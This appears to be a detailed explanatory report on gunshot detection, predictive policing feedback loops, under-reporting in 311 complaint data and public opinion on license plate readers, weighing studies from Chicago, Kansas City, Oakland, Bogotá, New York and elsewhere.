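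A reviewer at the company then listens to the recording and either rejects it or sends it to the police, usually within a minute of the shot. The system can't reliably detect shots fired indoors, with silencers or from guns of the smallest calibers.

Software picked out the sounds, but people had decided how urgent every alert would be. Chicago gave them all Priority 1, the same rank as a 911 emergency call about an immediate threat to life. Officers had to search within 25 meters of the location for victims, witnesses and evidence, which took about 20 minutes.

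### Faster arrival and more evidence

*The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024) is the largest evaluation. It covers Kansas City and Chicago, using more than a decade of data through 2019. Kansas City has had sensors over 3.5 square miles since 2012. Chicago began with 3 square miles that year and expanded to about 100 in 2017 and 2018. Because the sensors were not randomly assigned, the study compares each covered area with streets elsewhere in the same city, weighted so that their earlier crime trends match.

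Alerts in Kansas City came a median of 93 seconds before the first 911 call, according to Piza (2024), in *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*. When a report of shots came from a sensor, officers also stopped closer to the reported location, at 36 meters instead of 55 in Kansas City and 26 instead of 31 in Chicago. The table uses GPS records to show how many seconds officers took to arrive once their car was within 500 meters.

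| Incident | Kansas City, alert | Kansas City, 911 call | Chicago, alert | Chicago, 911 call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shots fired | 267 | 391 | 139 | 149 |
| Nonfatal shooting | 428 | 383 | 85 | 95 |
| Fatal shooting | 140 | 418 | 63 | 60 |

The Chicago differences measured by GPS are ten seconds or less. But a police report obtained by South Side Weekly, based on arrival times that officers logged, found that officers reached alerts more than two minutes sooner than 911 calls. Both figures could be right, because the GPS measure leaves out the time before the car is 500 meters away. VerBruggen cites a study of three other cities in which most of the time saved came from assigning an officer sooner, not from driving faster. The two-minute figure is uncertain, though, because Chicago officers often fail to log when they arrive.

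Police also collected 30 percent more ballistic evidence, such as shell casings, in Kansas City's sensor area than in the comparison area. They recovered 11 percent more guns, though that difference was not quite statistically significant. Gun recoveries rose in Chicago too, especially at fatal shootings.

### Shootings and solved cases

These gains did not lead to measurably fewer shootings or more solved cases in either city. Casings can link a gun to other crimes, but they don't show who fired it, and a shooter can get away before a patrol car arrives.

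In Chicago, Piza and colleagues estimated 15.6 more fatal shootings and 77.5 more nonfatal ones in covered areas than expected from the comparison areas. This is weak evidence that the sensors caused shootings, because the city expanded the system after a surge of gun violence in 2016 and started with the most violent districts, and the matching may not have fully corrected for that. A version of the Chicago analysis was published as *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024).

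The results don't rule out a benefit large enough to justify the price. VerBruggen reports that the team's Chicago estimates are compatible with anything from 0.7 fewer to 2.5 more fatal shootings per covered district over the study. The study counted 14 covered districts, so the favorable end would mean about ten fewer deaths in less than three years. The system cost Chicago about $9 million a year, and the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at almost $14 million. The Kansas City estimates are much less precise, ranging from 23 percent fewer fatal shootings to 30 percent more.

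Results elsewhere vary. VerBruggen cites one study that found 24 percent fewer assaults and homicides in the covered part of Winston-Salem, North Carolina, and another that found no significant reduction in violent crime in St. Louis. In Detroit, *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology* compared neighborhoods that got sensors in 2021 with others that got them in late 2022. Violent crime fell 6.5 percent and nonviolent crime rose 8.5 percent, but both changes were significant only at the 10 percent level. The paper concludes that the technology reduces violent crime, but the evidence for this is no stronger than the evidence that the technology increases nonviolent crime.

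Calls to report shots fell 22 percent in Kansas City's sensor area, but it is unclear whether people fired fewer shots or residents left the reporting to the sensors. *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (2026), from the University of Michigan's Ford School, summarizes another Detroit study, which found that 911 calls about gunshots fell 42 percent after the sensors arrived, then began to rise again the following year. The Ford School attributes the drop to less reporting rather than less shooting. If that is right, sensors can make 911 calls, one of the few independent measures of their accuracy, less reliable.

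### Alerts that lead to no evidence

The best-known criticism of ShotSpotter, the MacArthur Justice Center's *ShotSpotter creates thousands of dead-end police deployments*, reports that over 21 months in Chicago, 89 percent of deployments turned up no gun-related crime and 86 percent of alerts led to no report of any crime. Chicago's inspector general later found similarly that about 9 percent of alerts led to evidence of a gun crime.

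This doesn't mean 89 percent of the alerts were false alarms. A revolver leaves no casings, some shooters pick theirs up, and officers searching in the dark miss others. Edgeworth Economics (2022) calls it baseless to treat a missing police report as a measure of accuracy.

By contrast, the company's own figure of 97 percent accuracy is probably too high. According to VerBruggen, it comes from an analysis that the company commissioned and that counted the errors its clients reported. Officers who find nothing can seldom prove that the noise was a firecracker, so most false alarms would never be counted.

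In New York, officers confirmed 122 of the 940 alerts in June 2023 as shootings, classified 47 as unfounded and could not confirm the other 771. So the share that were gunfire could be anywhere from 13 to 95 percent. In Kansas City, officers were 15 percent more likely to classify reports of shots as unfounded in the sensor area, which suggests at least some false alarms.

In tests, the sensors identified 70 percent of the shots fired in St. Louis and more than 99 percent of those fired in Charleston, South Carolina. These figures measure how many gunshots the system catches, not how many of its alerts are gunshots. To test that, researchers would also have to set off fireworks and make other loud noises, then count how many produced an alert.

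Even an accurate alert can waste an officer's time if there is nothing left to find. That officers rarely find evidence after an alert therefore matters to a department deciding how to use its patrols, whether or not the noise was gunfire.

### Gunfire that nobody reports

SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, replies that its critics overlook the shootings nobody calls in. In *The Real Math Behind Detroit's Gunshot Detection Debate*, the company argues that without sensors, the response time to such gunfire is "never." In *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, it cites research in Washington, DC, and Oakland, California, that found only 12 percent of gunfire led to a 911 call about gunshots.

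That research used ShotSpotter's detections as its count of gunfire, so false alarms would make the reporting rate look too low. If half of the detections were fireworks and residents called only about real shots, the true rate would be 24 percent, and most gunfire would still go unreported.

However, the unreported incidents are usually less serious. Chicago's sensors produced more than 33,000 alerts between January and late September 2024, and about a quarter had a matching 911 call. Officers gave aid to a gunshot victim after 160 of the alerts, and only eight of those had no matching call. Officers responding to alerts without a call also recovered about 100 guns and 6,000 casings and made about 100 arrests. That is one gun recovered for every 250 such alerts and one victim aided for every 3,100. Whether this is worth the officers' time depends on what they would otherwise have done.

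Sensors could save lives by getting help to victims sooner, even when somebody also calls 911. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Researchers* (2024) analyzed this by comparing shootings on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without sensors, according to the Star Tribune. After the sensors went live, the share of victims who died was about 4 percentage points lower on the side that had them, compared with an overall rate of 17 percent. With 2,124 shootings in covered districts, as in 2023, that difference would mean 85 lives saved a year. The Crime Lab put the chance that the technology saves that many at roughly three in four, far below the usual standard for statistical significance.

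The estimate also looks too high. Eighty-five lives a year would be about seven per covered district, but Connealy and colleagues' results are consistent with at most 0.7 fewer deaths per district over the whole study. Both figures could be right only if covered districts had many more shootings than expected for some other reason. In Camden, New Jersey, police reached victims in 3.7 minutes with ShotSpotter and 5.4 without it, but researchers found no effect on deaths. A smaller survival benefit remains plausible, since faster treatment helps some victims.

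### Slower answers to other emergencies

An officer searching for casings can't answer another call. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2024) tests whether this delayed help for people who called 911. Twelve of Chicago's 22 police districts got full sensor coverage, at different times between January 2017 and May 2018. The paper compares how response times changed in each district when its sensors started with how they changed in districts without sensors at the time. It uses 3.58 million Priority 1 calls from 2016 to 2022 and excludes the sensor alerts.

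| Outcome for Priority 1 calls | Average | Change with sensors (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a dispatcher sends an officer | 282 seconds | +64 (22) |
| Time until an officer arrives | 771 seconds | +103 (29) |
| Calls that end in an arrest | 2.5% | −0.23 points (0.07) |

Officers arrived 13 percent later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9 percent, or one fewer arrest for about every 440 calls. Police also took 69 seconds longer to reach medical emergencies, where ambulance crews may have to wait for them if the scene is unsafe. The published version by Topper and Ferrazares (2026) reports nearly the same percentages for calls unrelated to gunfire.

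The timing of the delays suggests that the alerts caused them. Arrivals were delayed by 138 seconds on days when a district had fewer officers than usual, and by 60 seconds on other days. On the day shift, which had the fewest alerts, arrivals were barely delayed. Among days with working sensors, each additional alert in a district was associated with dispatch taking 6 seconds longer and officers arriving 8 seconds later.

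The study lacks arrival times for about 45 percent of the calls, though dispatch times are complete. When the researchers dropped the ten districts that never got sensors, the estimates stayed positive but were no longer statistically significant. Many districts also opened new support centers with crime-forecasting software around the same time, but accounting for those centers did not change the results much.

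VerBruggen's main objection is that the alerts seem too few to cause such long delays. A covered district had about six alerts a day, compared with an average of 73 Priority 1 calls. Topper and Ferrazares estimate that alerts took 75 hours of officers' time a day across the city. That is about six hours per district, which is less than one officer's shift and about half a percent of the hours officers worked there.

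A little extra work can cause long waits when almost every officer is busy. In the simplest queueing model, which has a single officer, the average wait is proportional to u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of time the officer is busy. Raising u from 80 to 80.5 percent lengthens the wait by 3 percent, but raising it from 97.5 to 98 percent lengthens it by 26 percent. The objection would therefore fail if the officers who answer urgent calls were almost always busy, as they may be on short-staffed nights.

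Still, alerts may not explain the whole delay. By the paper's own numbers, six alerts at 8 seconds each add up to 48 seconds, less than half of the 103-second delay in arrival. Even 48 seconds may be too high, because days with more gunfire are probably busier in other ways. The evidence that alerts slowed other calls is fairly strong, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

In the multitask model, alerts and 911 calls are substitutes because they need the same officers. Chicago's records included the slower 911 responses all along, but two common measures of the sensors' success, how quickly officers reach gunfire and how many casings they recover, leave them out. The city's rule that every alert was Priority 1 was enough to shift officers' effort from 911 calls to alerts, even though no software was optimizing an indicator.

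In an interview quoted in *Does ShotSpotter slow down response to 911 calls?* (Miller, 2024), Topper attributes the slowdown to Chicago's shortage of officers, so a better-staffed department might avoid it. The Detroit study found no significant change in police travel time, but if that measure starts when an officer sets out, it would not include a longer wait for dispatch.

A city could also prioritize some alerts over others. Evaluators in Durham, North Carolina, suggested giving lower priority to alerts with only one or two shots and no 911 call. Columbus, Ohio, raises an alert to top priority when a caller reports that someone has been shot. Waiting for a call loses some of the time the sensors save, but it keeps officers available for other emergencies.

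### Chicago without the sensors

Mayor Brandon Johnson announced in February 2024 that Chicago would drop ShotSpotter, as he had promised during his campaign. Johnson considered the system unreliable and blamed it in part for the death of Adam Toledo, a 13-year-old whom an officer shot in 2021 while responding to an alert. A 911 call had reported the same gunfire, so police might have gone there anyway. SoundThinking, which sells ShotSpotter, offered to cut its price by 48 percent, but the sensors were switched off that September.

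If alerts had delayed responses to other calls, ending the alerts should have made those responses faster. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compares the six months before the shutdown with the six months after. It reports that responses to Priority 1 calls not involving gunshots became 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had lost sensors, about twice the improvement elsewhere. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) points out that the first period was mostly spring and summer and the second mostly fall and winter, when Chicago gets fewer urgent calls. The seasonal drop probably improves response times most in high-crime areas, where the sensors were.

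The Justice Project also made the year-over-year comparison that SoundThinking said would show almost no effect, using the first nine months of 2024 and 2025. Responses became 2.36 minutes faster in areas that had lost sensors and 1.10 minutes faster elsewhere. The difference is 76 seconds, not far from the 103-second delay that Topper and Ferrazares had estimated when the sensors arrived.

SoundThinking also objects that the analysis leaves out gunshot calls. Leaving them out makes sense in a test of whether other callers waited longer, though it would be a serious flaw in a study of the response to gunfire. More seriously, the analysis gives no margin of error and doesn't adjust for falling crime, which may have freed more officers in the most violent areas. Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026) reports that Robert Vargas, who wrote the analysis, acknowledged it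 was not meant to establish causation.

After the shutdown, violent crime fell 11 percent and homicides fell 32 percent in areas that had lost sensors, according to the same year-over-year comparison. Murders were also falling nationwide, so nobody knows whether they would have fallen further in Chicago with the sensors on. By October 2025, the news site CWB Chicago had counted 55 incidents in which it thought ShotSpotter could have helped, including some in which people had been shot and nobody had called 911 about gunfire. The count doesn't show how many of these shootings the sensors would have detected or how many people they would have saved.

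Chicago may soon have gunshot sensors again. In October 2026, the city was preparing a pilot of new public safety technology (Moreno, 2026, *Chicago launches public safety technology pilot two years after ShotSpotter ended*). In a November referendum, voters overwhelmingly supported bringing back gunshot detection (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). On November 18, the city council set a 30-day deadline for the city's head of purchasing, who must either choose a company to supply the new sensors or say why that is taking longer (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

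## Data that record where people looked or who complained

While Chicago had gunshot sensors, alerts could come only from districts with microphones. Many other city records depend on where people look for problems or report them. Police find drugs mostly where they patrol, and a repair crew learns about a fallen branch when a resident reports it. An official or AI system with only the count can't distinguish a place with few problems from one where few people looked or complained.

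### How one extra record can grow

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 11 incidents in one and 10 in the other. Every day, a patrol goes to the district with more recorded incidents and finds and records one more. After 100 days, the totals are 111 and 10. The first district now seems to have eleven times as much crime because it started with one more recorded incident and so received every patrol. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's actions produce the data that guide its next actions.

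*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a milder version using an urn. The urn holds one ball for every recorded incident, red for one district and black for the other. Each day an officer draws a ball, patrols the district of that color and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same color. The district with more records gets more patrols, but not all of them.

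If both districts have the same crime rate, their shares of the patrols eventually settle at levels that depend on the starting records and on luck. Further patrols don't push the shares toward an even split. Starting from 11 and 10 balls, the first district's final share would be between 42 and 63 percent about two times out of three. Starting from one ball each, every final share is equally likely.

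If the officer has an 11 percent chance of discovering a crime in one district and a 10 percent chance in the other, the first district eventually gets all the patrols. But if each district starts with ten records and there is one patrol a day, the first would need roughly 800 years to get even two-thirds of the patrols. The shift is faster when crime rates differ more or when old records expire, as they did after a year in the Los Angeles version of PredPol. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighborhoods with records that expired at a rate of 1 percent per round. Within 1,000 days, nearly all patrols were going to the neighborhood with more crime, which had only 57 percent of the total.

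Their correction discards a share of each district's discoveries equal to that district's share of police visits. If one district gets 90 percent of the visits and the other gets 10 percent, the software discards 90 percent of the discoveries in the first and 10 percent in the second. With equal crime, both districts then add records at the same rate (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9). In the simulations, the corrected forecasts settled near the true shares. But the correction works only if both districts get some patrols. In the example that ended with 111 records, police never visit the second district, so the software would discard all 100 discoveries and its records would not change.

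Most police records don't start with a patrol. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report about 80 percent of the crimes that police hear about, and officers on the scene report about 6 percent. Ensign and colleagues show that residents' reports weaken the loop, provided they match actual crime. The quieter district's share of patrols then settles at

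x = (1 + k)/2 − √[((1 + k)/2)² − s × k],

where s is its true share of crime. To get k, multiply the residents' reports from both districts by the weight the forecast gives them, and divide by the weighted difference in discoveries between the districts. For the two Oakland neighborhoods, with equal weights, s is 0.43, k is 7.5 and x is 0.40. The busier neighborhood would get 60 percent of the patrols instead of 57. If only 6 percent of the records came from patrols, the error would be less than half a percentage point.

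By this formula, a forecast of burglaries should produce almost no runaway feedback. But the formula describes the urn model, not PredPol itself. When Ensign and colleagues ran PredPol's published algorithm on the Oakland data, it seemed to remain unstable even with many reports from residents, and it became stable only after the correction.

### Drug crime in Oakland

The feedback loop is more dangerous for crimes that have no victim to report them. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac tested PredPol's algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They combined a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics with a national health survey, and estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

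Lum and Isaac then had the algorithm choose places to patrol for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. The algorithm reproduced the pattern in the arrests. There was no feedback loop, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records.

In a second simulation, each patrol increased recorded crime in the targeted places by 20 percent. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was there. The 20 percent increase is an assumption, so the simulation shows how the forecast would respond if patrols found more crime, but not how much more they actually find.

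The comparison with the survey has a weakness, because the survey data are based on where drug users live, not where they buy or use drugs. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum replies that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession and that most drug use takes place indoors, often in private homes. The survey is therefore a reasonable guide to drug use. But street dealing may really be concentrated in a few areas, so patrols may not explain the whole 200-fold difference.

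The direction of the bias may also change over time. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates predictive policing in Baltimore, cautions that a few days of high crime in different neighborhoods could reverse it.

### Crimes that victims report

PredPol's makers replied that they don't predict drug crime or use arrest data. HunchLab's makers likewise said they relied on victims' reports of property and violent crime. These replies largely address the worry about runaway patrols, but victims may report less crime in some places than in others. Lum answered that machine learning will at best preserve any such bias in police data.

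*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested this with a simulation based on Bogotá, Colombia. A survey of about 10,000 residents asked whether they had been victims of a crime and whether they had reported it. The share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13 percent in the Usaquén district to 33 percent in two others. At these rates, 100 crimes in Usaquén produce 13 reports, while 60 crimes in Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims report, produce about 17.

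The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched the survey, then deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. They trained one model like PredPol's on the complete data and another on the reported crimes alone. Each day, each model picked the 50 one-kilometer squares it rated most dangerous. The model trained on complete data picked about the right number of squares in every district. The model trained on reported crimes picked 20 percent of the right number in Usaquén and 126 percent in Kennedy. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before this second model picked it. A simple moving average of past crimes had the same problem.

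The simulation contains no feedback loop, so this bias would exist even if patrols never changed the records. It also doesn't always hurt poor areas. The model would have sent too few patrols to Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts. Akpinar and colleagues also cite evidence that in the United States, assault victims were especially likely to report the crime when both they and their attacker were Black.

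A city that knows its reporting rates could divide each forecast by the local rate. In the simulation, this brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the true number, but the corrected forecasts often picked the wrong squares because the survey gave only one rate per district. Such surveys also usually record where victims live, not where the crime happened.

Patrols may also affect whether people report crimes. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research showing that residents who see the police as just and legitimate are more willing to report crimes. Akpinar and colleagues cite a Milwaukee study that found that residents of Black neighborhoods were much less likely to report crimes after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. If heavy patrols make people distrust the police, victims might report fewer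 crimes while officers discover more themselves, so recorded crime could rise or fall without any change in actual crime.

*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) presents a newer method that looks for such gaps without a survey. The method compares each area's pattern of crime reports with those of otherwise similar areas and flags areas whose patterns differ. It doesn't estimate how much crime goes unreported, and somebody still has to investigate why a flagged area differs.

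### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

In the Los Angeles trial, officers got either the software's map or a crime analyst's, chosen at random each day. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler compared whom the police arrested on the two kinds of days in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). The table adds up their figures for the three police divisions, after an adjustment to North Hollywood's because it had fewer days with the software's map.

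| Place and map | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole divisions, analyst's map | 2,245 (41%) | 2,470 (45%) | 755 (14%) |
| Whole divisions, software's map | 2,164 (41%) | 2,447 (46%) | 714 (13%) |
| Marked boxes, analyst's map | 82 (49%) | 67 (40%) | 20 (12%) |
| Marked boxes, software's map | 182 (56%) | 112 (34%) | 32 (10%) |

Across the divisions, the ethnic mix of arrests was almost the same with both maps. But the marked boxes had only 3 to 6 percent of the arrests, so even a large change inside them would hardly affect the totals. Inside the boxes, the Black share of arrests was 56 percent with the software's map and 49 percent with the other map, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

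Arrests in the boxes roughly doubled when officers used the software's map. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the software's better forecasts, since its boxes had more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. Dividing by recorded crime would be misleading, though, if some of those crimes were recorded only because officers were there to discover them.

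The trial is fairly good evidence that replacing these analysts with software did not greatly change the ethnic mix of arrests. It can't show that either map was fair, because the analysts may have been biased too, and it has no data on stops or searches. It also doesn't test for a feedback loop, because the two maps alternated in the same divisions, so any incidents officers discovered because of one map were in the records used for both. Brantingham and colleagues disclose that two of the three authors co-founded PredPol and were its directors.

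In *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, examined where PredPol sent police rather than whom they arrested. It analyzed 5.9 million predictions for 38 US cities and counties, which the company had left on an unsecured server. In 20 of the 38 places, most white residents lived in areas with fewer predictions than the median area or none at all. The same was true of most Black residents in only four places and most Latino residents in seven. PredPol's chief executive called the data incomplete and erroneous, but the company didn't dispute that the predictions were authentic.

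Without an independent measure of crime, these figures can't show whether the software sent too many patrols to Black and Latino areas. PredPol's founders had found that in Indianapolis it would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents. They devised a version that reduced the gap but was somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt it, saying it would give less protection to the neighborhoods with the most victims. That argument is fair if extra patrols prevent crime, but the evidence that they do is mixed. In a Pittsburgh trial that Akpinar and colleagues cite, serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in temporary hot spots and 24 percent in chronic ones, and police made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols. The Los Angeles researchers estimated that patrols using the software's maps reduced crime by 7.4 percent, though their method leaves that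 figure uncertain. The Shreveport trial found no clear reduction.

### Checking forecasts against reported crime

Patrols can distort a test of a crime forecast by preventing the predicted crime or finding crimes that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Plainfield, New Jersey, offered an unusual chance to avoid this problem because its police paid for PredPol (later renamed Geolitica) but said they rarely if ever used it to direct patrols. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared the predictions for most of 2018 with the city's crime reports. It excluded the 129 predictions for which an officer had visited the predicted location, leaving 23,631.

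A prediction counted as correct if someone reported the right type of crime in the right box during the right shift. Of 5,722 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 were correct, or 0.6 percent. For burglary, 0.1 percent were correct. The software correctly predicted 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the types it covered, or 10 percent.

The Markup concluded that the software was only slightly better than throwing darts at a map. That seems about right for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, and the same number of boxes placed at random would have produced about 3 correct predictions of robbery or assault, compared with the software's 32. Random boxes are easy to beat, though, and The Markup didn't compare the software with a map of the previous year's crimes.

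This check counts unreported crimes as misses. The Markup cites a federal survey in which 41 percent of victims of violent crime had told the police. If that rate applied everywhere in Plainfield, counting the unreported crimes would raise the 0.6 percent to about 1.4 percent. If people in some neighborhoods report more than others, software that sends police to those neighborhoods would score better on the check, because the forecast and the check rely on the same reports.

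### Who complains to the city

In many North American cities, residents can report a pothole, a broken hydrant or a cold apartment by calling 311 or using an app. New York City gets more than 3 million such reports a year. Its inspectors usually check a building's heat and hot water only after a tenant complains, according to *Estimating reporting bias in 311 compliant data*. If no tenant in a cold building complains, the city may have no record of the problem.

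Kontokosta and Hong (2021), in *Bias in smart city governance*, examine how differences in complaining between neighborhoods affect the fairness of decisions based on 311 data. They call the limited attention to this bias a troubling omission, because cities increasingly use these data to plan and run services. If software sent road crews first to the streets with the most complaints, a street with 20 potholes and 5 complaints would wait behind one with 10 potholes and 8 complaints.

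Measuring the bias is hard because a neighborhood with few complaints may simply have few problems. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, avoid this difficulty by using duplicate reports. Once a first report shows that a problem exists, they count how many more arrive before an inspector comes, up to a limit of 100 days. The number of later reports divided by the total waiting time is the reporting rate, and one divided by that rate is the average time between the start of a problem and its first report.

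Suppose 50 fallen branches in one neighborhood each wait 10 days for an inspector after the first report, and residents send 100 duplicate reports in that time. Residents therefore report each branch 100 ÷ (50 × 10) = 0.2 times a day, so a new branch lies there for an average of 5 days before anyone reports it. If another neighborhood sends only 25 duplicates over the same total time, the average delay is 20 days. The calculation doesn't require knowing how many branches fell. It can also estimate the share that nobody reports. If branches disappear after 20 days anyway, that share is 2 percent in the first neighborhood and 37 percent in the second.

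Liu and colleagues applied the method to reports about New York's street trees from 2017 to 2020 and to more than 900,000 reports in Chicago. People in some neighborhoods reported similar problems three times as fast as people in others. The table gives the estimated average delay before the first report in two New York boroughs.

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, such as a tree that may fall | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
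| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots affecting a sewer or sidewalk | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

The ratios between boroughs are more reliable than the numbers of days. The model treats about two-thirds of the problems as ones that would get no second report in the period and calculates the delays from the reporting rate for the rest. The method also requires independent reports, so it works for a tree on a public street but not for bedbugs in an apartment, where the few people who know about them probably talk to each other.

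In New York, reports came faster in neighborhoods that were denser, richer, whiter or had more college graduates. Each association was fairly small. A neighborhood whose white share was one standard deviation higher had a reporting rate about 6 percent higher. Some of these patterns differed in Chicago, so a correction based on New York's demographics might not work there.

A common indicator, the time from a request to the repair, leaves out the wait before the request. If crews fixed every hazard within a day of the first report, the indicator would be the same in Manhattan and Queens, but the average time from the hazard's appearance to its repair would be 3.2 days in Manhattan and 5.3 in Queens. Officials schedule these repairs today, but software that minimized the same indicator would also fail to account for the days before the first report.

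Residents' reporting is only part of the problem. For the most dangerous trees, the time from the start of the hazard to the repair was about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. People in the Bronx reported such trees quickly, but the city was slow to fix them. Liu and colleagues calculate that cutting inspections and repairs to a day each would bring Queens, the Bronx and Staten Island close to Brooklyn's time. Matching Manhattan would also require faster reporting or inspectors who go out without waiting for a call.

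New York's parks department, where one of the three researchers works, was considering several changes in response. It could rank problems by when they probably began instead of when somebody reported them, send more staff to neighborhoods that report slowly, or inspect those neighborhoods routinely.

### Where the sensors are

Sensors can record events that residents don't report, but only where someone has decided to install them. There is much less evidence about who gets left out of sensor data than about who gets left out of complaint data. Chicago's gunshot sensors covered only some police districts, and about a quarter of their alerts had a matching 911 call. If two districts had the same amount of gunfire, the one with microphones could therefore have had about four times as many recorded incidents. The Markup reported that Plainfield's police kept ShotSpotter gunshot alerts among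 their crime reports, so where the microphones were could affect any forecast based on those reports.

The bias can also favor the places with sensors, as it did when Chinese officials targeted pollution near air monitors. A gunshot sensor may bring a neighborhood faster help, more police stops or both, so not having one isn't always a disadvantage.

Moving sensors can cover places that fixed ones miss. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Residents Algorithms See Different Problems* compares 311 requests with street scans that use computer vision to identify damage. The scans find damage whether or not anyone nearby uses 311, so cities can check complaints against them. But each scan records a street at a single moment, while the 311 data cover 14 years of what residents thought worth reporting. A city that replaced complaints with scans would find more unreported potholes but learn less about which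 problems bother people most.

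## How residents respond to sensor programs

Some residents complain about the sensors themselves. In the United States in 2026, a main subject of complaints was the license plate reader, a camera that records each passing vehicle's plate, location and time in a database police can search. In surveys, people accept these cameras for some purposes and reject them for others. Nearly 300 local governments have dropped them since the start of 2025, and officials have cited privacy, misuse and public distrust more often than poor results.

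### Support depends on the purpose

In the National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers*, 54.4 percent of 1,435 US adults opposed police use of the cameras in their community and 34.6 percent supported it. But 88.3 percent accepted using them to find missing or abducted children, while 17.7 percent accepted using them to monitor protests. The cameras take the same pictures for both purposes, so a general question about support doesn't measure how much people's views depend on the use.

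Many opponents would also rather restrict the cameras than remove them. Police1's *Survey*, a police news site's report on the same poll, says that 44.8 percent of respondents wanted existing programs to continue with new restrictions and 15.6 percent wanted no change. Only a third wanted the programs to end, so at least a fifth of all respondents opposed the cameras but did not choose to end existing programs.

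Trust in the local police reduces opposition to the cameras but doesn't eliminate it. Among people who rated their own department in the top third for fairness and respect, 31.6 percent still opposed them. One reason may be that other agencies could get the data. Worry that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could get it divided liberals and conservatives more than anything else in the survey. About 53 percent of respondents would limit storage to 30 days for data unconnected to a crime, and another 21 percent thought police should not collect such data at all. Los Angeles stores its license plate data for five years, which roughly three-quarters of these respondents would reject.

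The institute concludes that safeguards change minds and messages don't, but its figures for the two aren't comparable. The figures for messages measure a change in opinion: accurate but one-sided messages moved policy preferences by only 4.4 points one way and 3.0 the other. For safeguards, 57.5 percent of respondents predicted that their own support would rise if their department adopted the ones they had picked. A rise in support could also mean going from strong to mild opposition.

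Albany, California, tried something like this in September 2026. The city had sought vendors that would give residents a public dashboard on how police used the data, and it proposed to replace 34 cameras from Flock Safety, the best-known supplier, with 24 from Motorola. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that most speakers at the council meeting wanted no cameras at all and that the council rejected the contract. Councilman John Miki said that residents trusted the police department but not the companies that gathered the data or others who might obtain it. People who attend council meetings tend to have strong views, so this doesn't refute the survey, but it suggests that better rules won't satisfy some opponents.

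Poll results also vary with who asks and how. Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers* summarizes a YouGov survey of 20,000 people in which 46 percent opposed the cameras and 38 percent supported them, although a majority had supported them a year earlier. Winona Radio reports that a survey of 1,000 adults by the camera maker Hanwha Vision America found 77.9 percent support, but nearly half of those supporters insisted on strict rules. About 40 percent of respondents supported the cameras without that condition, which is close to YouGov's 38 percent, so the results may differ partly because of how each poll treated conditional support.

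KSL's *Americans support targeted AI surveillance, oppose 'indiscriminate' monitoring* reports that a Harris Poll for LiveView Technologies, another surveillance company, likewise found support for targeted uses and opposition to indiscriminate monitoring. In a CivicScience poll, 52 percent of people with an opinion wanted police to enter a case number for every search, 43 percent wanted to cancel contracts over privacy, and 41 percent wanted to block federal agencies' access. The National Policing Institute's survey recruited volunteers online and weighted their answers to match the census, so its exact percentages are less reliable than the large differences between purposes.

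Attitudes also differ between countries. *Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) reports a survey of internet users in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States about facial recognition. Acceptance was highest in China and lowest in Germany. In all four countries, people associated the technology more with convenience and security than with state control. Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticize their government, so the real gap could be smaller.

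### Whether people change what they do

Surveillance could harm people who have done nothing wrong if it makes them avoid a protest, a clinic or a place of worship. In the National Policing Institute's survey, 11.6 percent of respondents, about 166 people, said concern about the cameras had affected where they drove or whether they went somewhere in the past year. Nobody checked these answers against actual trips. The figure also doesn't distinguish between taking a different street once and no longer going to a mosque, though only the second is a serious loss.

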